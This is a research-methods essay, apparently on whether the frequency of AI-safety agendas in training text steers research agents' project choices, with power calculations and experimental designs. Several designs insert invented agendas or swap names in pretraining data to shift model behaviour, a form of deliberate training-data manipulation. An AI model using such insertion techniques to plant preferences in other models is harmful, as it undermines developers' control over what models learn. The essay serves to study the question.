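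Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. These pairs should be easy to judge, so 60% is a poor result.

With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model's accuracy is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may be barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 60% at the highest, so an agent that thinks for longer before choosing a project may choose better.

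The wording of the request also influenced the models' judgement. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and in 18 of the pairs both proposals answered the same one. The models were instructed to judge the quality of the research, but they often judged how directly it answered the question instead. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5's accuracy was 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. An agent told to "reduce deception in language models" might prefer a project that repeats those words to a better one that approaches the problem indirectly.

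The human scores also complicate the merit view, because experts may not share a ranking that agents could follow for most pairs of reasonable projects. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs. According to an analysis of their conversations, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and ease. Another 17% came from someone misreading the proposal.

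Even the filtered labels come largely from a few people, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92. A model with sound but different taste would score lower for disagreeing with that researcher.

These results make it less likely that the Averroes agents converged because they all recognized the best projects, but they don't rule it out. The researchers rated each proposal as a four-month project for two people, whereas an agent may choose a project because it's doable in a day. Models may also be better at comparing whole agendas, which they have read a lot about, than at comparing two short proposals by the same author.

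The scores also give a rough idea of how much worse an agent's choices might be if it picked at random, which Averroes could not measure. In 100 choices between two proposals from the benchmark, Fable 5 would pick the experts' favourite about 60 times and a coin toss about 50 times, so picking at random would lose about ten good choices. The loss would be smaller with any of the other models, but it could be larger when an agent has many options and one is outstanding. If models judge proposals this poorly, though, an agent loses little by picking at random instead of choosing its favourite.

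### Do the choices match the published work?

Researchers need counts of published safety work by topic to find out whether agents favour the largest agendas. The most complete survey is Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety. For the third review, the group processed every alignment paper on arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum (where many safety researchers publish) and a year of Twitter posts. It sorted about 800 links into agendas and published the data as a spreadsheet.

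The review is better as a list of agendas than as a measure of their size. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, left out policy and misuse, and warns that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write papers about. An agenda still taking shape in private documents would look smaller than it is. Agents probably have a similar bias, because their training and searches also depend on what people have written down.

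The size of a research agenda can be measured by staff as well as by papers. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, its term for adjusting a model's outputs through further training. Most are on companies' post-training teams, which don't publish everything they do, so this agenda might rank higher by staff than by papers. Its rank in pretraining data could differ from both, because popular ideas also appear in news articles, blog posts and copies of them.

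No published study appears to compare agents' choices of safety project with counts like these, or with the frequency of agendas in pretraining data, so it is unknown whether they match at the level of agendas. The only match found so far is in methods, in the work by Chen and colleagues. Averroes has released its data, so someone could sort the 120 agents' projects into Arb Research's agendas and compare the rankings without much effort.

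Even if the rankings matched, that would not show that publishing about an agenda steers agents towards it. Suppose people and agents both choose projects they can finish in a month, and agendas A, B and C offer 60, 30 and 10 such projects. People publish 600 papers on A, 300 on B and 100 on C, and 100 agents split 60, 30 and 10. The match is perfect, although the number of papers had no effect on the agents. Publishing another 100 papers on C would not change their choices. To distinguish this case from steering, researchers would need an experiment that changes only the number of documents.

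A match could also arise because agents do slightly better work on crowded topics, as the economics results from Zampa suggest, and choose those topics for that reason. An agent that searches the web will also find more pages about a large agenda than a small one, which could produce a match even if pretraining had no influence.

New research agendas could help separate the effect of search from the effect of pretraining. Arb Research describes a recent agenda that quickly led to a stream of papers, on how training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. A model whose training text ended before those papers appeared did not see them in pretraining. If agents based on that model often chose to work on the topic, and stopped when they lost access to search, what they had read through search would be the likely cause.

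The frequency view could still be right if each agenda's share of the proposals differed from its share of the documents. If post-training squares the pretrained probabilities, as in the earlier example of sharpening, agendas with 60%, 30% and 10% of the documents would receive about 78%, 20% and 2% of the proposals. Squaring changes the shares but keeps the agendas in the same order, so the order is a better test. The counts must also include only documents written before the agents started work, because agents now write papers, and counting those would make the literature match the agents' choices simply because they wrote part of it.

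## Experiments that could settle whether agendas steer agents

No published experiment appears to have changed how often a safety agenda occurs in training text and then let agents choose a project. Five designs could help fill that gap. Three use existing models, and the other two, inserting invented agendas and swapping agendas' names, require new training. Most compare how often agents propose something, which takes more sessions, and often more models, than one might expect.

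### How many sessions and how many models

Suppose extra documents raise an agenda's share of proposals from 2% to 5%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. In each group they need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

sessions, where the 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.05, the square bracket is 0.0671, the squared difference is 0.0009, and n is 585. With only 120 agents in each group, the size of the Averroes study, researchers would detect the same rise about a quarter of the time. Smaller effects are much harder to find. If ten new documents doubled agenda C's share from 1% to 2%, it would take about 2,300 sessions per group to notice.

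These figures treat every session as independent evidence, which is fine for measuring how one model behaves but not for measuring how its training text affected it. If researchers train one model with the extra documents and one without, the two will also differ because of the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. The seed affects every session with a model, so running more sessions can't separate its effect from that of the documents. Testing 585 pupils at one school that uses a teaching method and 585 at one that doesn't has the same problem, because the schools may differ in other ways.

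Chance differences between training runs can be large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times on the same data, changing only the seed. Its scores on a 1,000-question test in Greek were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The usual margin of error for a test of that length is 3.4 points, so anyone who had run only the first two would probably have taken the gap for a real effect. They calculated that they would need about 11 training runs per group for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Some behaviour was much steadier, such as the language of reasoning, which was Greek in all three versions.

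Results also vary between pretraining runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only their initial parameters differed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), most gains from a training method held up across three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Rare agendas may be especially unstable. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds agree less about uncommon tokens than common ones, and less about words that carry content than about words such as "the".

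Nobody has measured how much research proposals vary between training runs. Suppose the rate at which models propose some agenda averages 2% across runs, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An experiment with one model per group and 585 sessions per model would show a significant difference about a third of the time even if the documents had no effect, and adding sessions would make these false positives more common. An experiment with six models per group and 200 sessions per model would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%.

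Researchers could estimate the variation with less compute before committing to a design. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes taking a model 90% of the way through training and finishing it three times on different data, which takes about as much compute as 1.2 full runs. The average score hardly varied, though scores on single tasks varied more. This method misses any differences that arise earlier in training. Researchers could also use the 50 models in *PolyPythias* (2025), which cover ten seeds at each of five sizes. The largest has 410 million parameters, far too few to plan research, but it could still show how much the probability of an agenda's name changes with the seed.

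### Regressing proposals on document counts

The cheapest design needs an open-data model such as Olmo 3 and a list of perhaps 40 safety agendas with their aliases. Researchers count the training documents that discuss each agenda, ask the model for a safety project in several thousand fresh sessions, and sort the proposals by agenda. They then fit

log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = a + b log Dᵢ + c Mᵢ + d Aᵢ + e Cᵢ.

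Here pᵢ is agenda i's share of the proposals, Dᵢ its document count, Mᵢ the average rating experts give its merit, Aᵢ its age and Cᵢ its citations. The left side is the log-odds that a proposal is for agenda i. Some agendas will never come up, which makes their log-odds minus infinity, so researchers should fit the equation to the proposal counts by logistic regression.

If b is 0, document counts make no difference once the other things are equal. If b is 1, doubling the documents doubles the odds, which is roughly what happens to rare agendas in a model that reproduces the proportions in its training text. A value of 2 would match the sharpening that raters could cause by favouring typical text. Fitting the equation to the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model would show whether post-training raises or lowers b.

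All this takes a few thousand sessions and some days of experts' time. The main flaw is that frequency and merit are correlated, and the equation can separate their effects only as well as the ratings measure merit.

Suppose models choose purely on merit, merit has a correlation of 0.6 with the log of the document count, and half the variation in the ratings of merit is noise. With merit and log counts both measured in standard deviations, a regression that includes the ratings gives the log count a coefficient of 0.37, when the true value is 0. Leaving the ratings out would give 0.60, so including them removes less than half of the error. The real share of noise may be higher, since safety researchers initially agreed on only 53% of pairs of proposals for the *TASTE* benchmark.

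The counts also contain errors. According to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), copies in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, are often near-duplicate documents. Researchers should group these before counting, and separate documents that argue for an agenda from those that argue against it. With only 40 agendas, two or three unusual ones could change the answer, however many sessions researchers run.

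### Models from before and after an agenda appeared

A new agenda goes from no documents to many within a year or two. Researchers can compare a model whose training text ends before that with a later one from the same developer, with search turned off for both. They can also track agendas whose frequency stayed about the same, because a newer model may propose different things for unrelated reasons.

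For example, suppose the older model proposes the new agenda's central idea in 1% of sessions and the newer one does so in 6%, while an established agenda goes from 4% to 5%. The estimated effect is (6 − 1) − (5 − 4), or 4 percentage points. If the older model had already proposed the idea in 6% of sessions, it could evidently do so without training on the new literature, and that literature would explain little of the newer model's 6%.

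Work on test scores provides a precedent: Wei and colleagues cite Li and Flanigan's finding that language models do better on test sets released before their training cutoff than on later ones. The comparison is inexpensive because it needs only sessions with the models. It works on open models and on the strongest closed ones, about which no other design here can reveal much. Researchers would have to estimate the change in frequency from public text, but a change from no documents to thousands should be easy to detect.

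The main flaw is that the two models differ in much more than their documents about one agenda. The newer one is usually more capable and has had different post-training. New agendas also tend to follow discoveries that would interest any good researcher, and the newer model's training data covers the discovery as well as the agenda. Following several agendas through several generations of models would help. If documents matter, models should propose each agenda more often once their training cutoff passes its start date, whereas there is no reason to expect a general gain in ability to produce increases at those dates.

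Two smaller problems are easier to handle. All the shares add up to 100%, so a new agenda's gain may come from the agendas used for comparison, which exaggerates the effect. Using many comparison agendas limits this. The older model may also have learned about the new agenda despite its training cutoff, because some of its later training text may come from newer models. Asking it to explain the agenda by name is a simple check.

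### Tracing a proposal to its training text

The designs so far don't show which documents matter. Two kinds of tool try to connect a particular output to particular training text.

OLMoTrace, by Liu and colleagues, looks for exact matches between a model's output and its training corpus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it works. The program splits the output into tokens. Starting at each token that begins a word, it uses infini-gram's sorted index to find the longest stretch of text that also occurs in the corpus. It adjusts stretches that would break a word and drops any that lie inside a longer one. In a short biography of Celine Dion, for example, one match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The program then retrieves documents containing the matches and ranks them by the words they share with the output.

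A match proves that a phrase was in the training text, but not that the document led the model to its proposal. Plans for agenda A will tend to have more matches than plans for agenda C simply because A has more documents. Rewording also undermines the method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on 7-token snippets, but above 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke the match into fragments that many files share. An agent that describes an agenda in its own words would cause the same problem.

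Influence functions aim at causes. They estimate how a model's penalty on some output z′ would change if its developers had left out a training document z:

I(z, z′) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Here g is a gradient, which lists how much the penalty on a text changes with a small change in each parameter. If the gradients for z and z′ point the same way, training on z also makes z′ more likely. H describes how steeply the average penalty on the training text rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Dividing by H gives less weight to parameter changes that would raise that average sharply.

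The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the penalty, which language models rarely reach. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, therefore tested three approximations of it against retraining. They removed the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact, trained a second small model on the rest, and kept the cases that only the model trained on all the sentences had learned. Then they checked whether the sentences with the highest influence scores were the ones they had removed.

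For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both things the fact connects. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of them, such as Paris without France. These sentences may have helped by making Paris a likelier answer in general, but nobody would recognize them as the source of the fact. This mismatch may matter less for larger models, since *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier work in which it narrowed as models grew.

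Sindlinger and colleagues also subtracted a sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. Researchers studying agendas could likewise subtract a document's influence on a plan for agenda A from its influence on a similarly worded plan for agenda C. Without this subtraction, the most influential documents might just be ones that teach a model how to write research plans.

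Tracing takes far less compute than pretraining a large model. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours. *STRIDE* (2026) reports a newer method that took 9.9 hours for a model with 1.38 billion parameters. It also compared methods' predictions with the measured effects of 256 subsets of the training data. The predictions of a method based on shared words had a correlation of only about 0.09 with those effects, so a document's resemblance to a plan is weak evidence that the document caused the plan.

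The main flaw of influence scores is that they are estimates, and retraining the model with another seed can change them. They are most useful for suggesting which kinds of document to test, such as survey articles, funding calls or forum posts about choosing a project. Researchers would then have to remove those documents and retrain the model, as in *Rewriting History*.

### Inserting fictitious agendas

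If researchers invent the agendas, they can set the number of documents about each one, as in the experiment on Ana and Ben. They might begin with 40 agendas, each with a name, a problem and a method that no existing text describes. Experts would rate the agendas, and researchers would group them into sets of four with similar ratings. For the first model, they would randomly assign 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 documents to the agendas in each set, using each number once. They would then rotate the numbers across three more models, so that every agenda is tested with every number of documents.

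*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes similar balancing for book excerpts. Its 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts appeared between 1 and 128 times in training, and the groups were similar in how predictable their text was to another model.

The documents should vary in wording and format but make the same case for each agenda, and none should call an agenda popular. They should be spread evenly through pretraining, because models can forget early text, and Wei and colleagues found that text inserted only in the last quarter of training was easier to extract. All the models then go through the same post-training, which mentions none of the agendas, and receive the same open-ended request to propose a safety project.

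This is the only design that changes the number of documents without changing the agendas' merit. The agendas with no documents show how often a model invents the idea on its own, or how often a judge wrongly thinks it has. Researchers should also check that each model can explain each agenda it has read about. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) offers a way to find the smallest number of documents that is enough. Every 1,000 training steps, its program measured how well a model knew some invented facts and adjusted how often those facts appeared.

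They also saved money by running ten unrelated experiments in a single training run. This changed 1.8% of the run's 210 billion tokens, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 55.5% to 55.2%. To check for interference, they briefly trained a half-finished model on the data for one experiment at a time and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no interference, but warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviour. Experiments on rival agendas do this, because the agendas compete for the same proposals. Training a few extra models, each with a single invented agenda, would show how much combining the agendas changes the results.

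Wei and colleagues needed 7,620 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Eight such models, enough for every agenda to appear twice at every dose, would take about 61,000 GPU-hours, or $122,000 at $2 an hour. Using separate models for each dose, with six per dose, would triple that. Post-training would add roughly $12,000 per model, based on the computing costs in *Athanor* (2026), where AI agents post-trained a model from start to finish.

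The main flaw is that a model of this size can name a project but is a poor researcher. A stronger model might judge agendas more on their merits. Researchers could instead add the documents during further training of a better open model, using software that Bordt and Pawelczyk have released for OLMo models. But documents added late in training can have more effect than those added early, as Tice and colleagues found when they measured models' conduct before post-training.

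The doses also need to be converted to equivalent amounts in larger corpora. At 1,000 tokens each, 1,000 documents make up 0.001% of a 100-billion-token corpus. The same share of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would be 59,000 documents. If the effect depends on relative frequency, as memorization did, the top dose represents a very prominent agenda.

### Swapping the names of two agendas

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) moved a model's habit from one word to another by editing its mid-training text. They studied Olmo-3-7B before any post-training. In its mid-training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the worked solutions in which a model thinks aloud. When they made the model start its answer with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning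 scored 75%.

To test whether the training text had given the word this effect, the researchers went back to the end of pretraining and trained the model on three versions of 10 billion tokens of mid-training text. The first version was the original text. The renamed version replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The redirected version made the same change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The table shows accuracy on the maths problems when the researchers supplied each opening.

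| Opening | Original text | Renamed text | Redirected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

On one algebra problem, the model trained on the original text followed "Chicken" with a puzzle about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the renamed text solved the problem, and it still used "chicken" to mean the bird in other contexts. After 100 billion tokens of renamed text, the "Chicken" opening reached 76.9%, compared with 18.2% without the renaming.

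The researchers trained each version only once, all with the same seed and data order, but a change from 2.4% to 37.2% is too large to be due to chance. They got similar results when they replaced "Alright" with "Duck", and when they repeated both edits in another model, SmolLM3. This is strong evidence that associations in training text can create a habit.

Renaming cut the probability that the model would choose "Okay" after the blank line from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, but the word still worked when the researchers supplied it. A research agent could likewise stop proposing an agenda it still knows about.

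The results are less clear about frequency. "Hmm" opened 13 of 148,607 worked solutions, but starting the model's answer with it gave 30.4% accuracy, almost as high as with "Okay". Pretraining had presumably already linked "Hmm" to thinking aloud. In SmolLM3, changing about 1,500 openings to "Chicken" raised accuracy with that opening from 1.1% to 11.7%. When the training data included more worked solutions, with about 27,700 openings changed, accuracy rose from 1.4% to 25.8%. The gain seems to grow with the number of changed openings, but the extra solutions also improved accuracy with other openings.

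For agendas, researchers would swap the names of A and C, including all their aliases, throughout a mid-training mix, so that every description of A's method uses C's name and vice versa. If an agent still proposes A's method but calls it C, its choice depends on the method's description, whereas if it proposes "A" but describes C's method, its choice depends on the familiar name.

This separates the effect of the name from the effect of the idea, but it doesn't separate frequency from merit, because A's method keeps both its 900 documents and its strengths. Researchers could separate those two with a narrower edit that swaps the names only where somebody announces a choice of project without giving reasons, and leaves all the descriptions alone. If agents then proposed C's method more often, they would be copying the choices in their training data, since the text on each method's merits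 would not have changed.

Based on figures from Wei and colleagues, training a model of this size on 10 billion tokens takes about 760 GPU-hours, so six runs of each of the two versions would take about 9,100. The main flaw is that the model has already been pretrained on the original text. "Okay" kept its effect after the renaming, so if a swap changed nothing, it could be because names don't matter or because pretraining had already fixed their effect. Agendas' names also tend to mean something. Text in which "debate" refers to inspecting a model's internal workings would mostly confuse the model, so the swap suits agendas with arbitrary names or acronyms.

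### Running each design with search on and off

An agent with search may propose agenda C because of a page it has just read, and the letter experiment showed how much one page can affect an agent. Researchers should therefore run each design both with and without search. Suppose more training documents raise C's share from 2% to 5% without search, but only from 6% to 7% with it. The added documents would then have a real effect on agents without search but make little difference to agents that search.

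Such comparisons need larger groups. Researchers would need about 930 sessions in each of the four combinations of documents and search to detect that search removes a three-point effect entirely.

The regression includes the number of search results for each agenda as another variable. In the comparison of older and newer models, running the older model with search on shows whether reading about an agenda can substitute for training on it. Tracing has to include the pages an agent opened, because a matching phrase may come from them.

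The web contains nothing about invented agendas, so researchers would build a private search engine and vary the number of pages about each agenda separately from the number of training documents about it. If they swap names in the training documents, they must also swap them in the pages, or the agent will read text that contradicts its training.

The instructions also have to stay the same within each comparison. In two of Fujimura's development runs, the instructions named future autonomous research agents as the readers, and 16 of 19 candidate questions in one run and 15 of 18 in the other concerned language models or research practice. Repeating each comparison with several wordings would keep the result from depending on one sentence.

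### What counts as proposing an agenda

An agent might call an ordinary agenda A experiment "agenda C" because it has seen the name, or it might arrive at C's method without using the name, so researchers should record the name and the method separately. To identify the method, they could write a checklist before the first session that covers the problem, the intervention and the measurement, and count a plan only if it matches agenda C on all three. If new documents increased only the use of the name, they would have changed how agents describe their work without changing what they work on.

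Thousands of plans are too many for people to read, so a language model would probably have to classify most of them. Even a fairly accurate model's errors make a rare agenda harder to measure. Suppose the model recognizes 90% of the plans for agenda C and wrongly assigns 2% of other plans to C. A true rise from 2% to 5% would then be measured as a rise from 3.8% to 6.4%, and detecting it would take about 1,080 sessions per group instead of 585. In the group with the 2% true rate, more than half of the plans assigned to C would be mistakes.

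If people check a random sample, researchers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them with

true share = (observed share − f) / (s − f),

where s is the share of real cases that the judge recognizes and f is the share of other plans that it wrongly counts. The correction fails if the errors depend on the dose. A judge may recognize a famous agenda from a vague hint and miss an obscure one, which would create a false link between frequency and proposals. It should therefore read a description of every agenda, and it should be free to answer "none of these".

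Researchers should also try to fool the judge, for example by giving it mislabeled plans. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report six faults in their own measurements, and each led them to believe something false until they found the fault with a control.

A stated plan can differ from the work that follows. Anthropic's jailbreak teams, for example, soon converged on a few methods whatever ideas they started with. A plan takes minutes to write but may take days to carry out, so researchers could collect a plan from every session, then let only the agents that chose C and a random sample of the others continue. Whoever classifies the finished work should look at the code and logs without seeing the plan.

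If half the agents that plan to work on C do something else, and no other agents switch to it, a rise from 2% to 5% in the share planning to work on C becomes a rise from 1% to 2.5% in the share that do. Detecting the smaller rise would take about 1,200 sessions per group.
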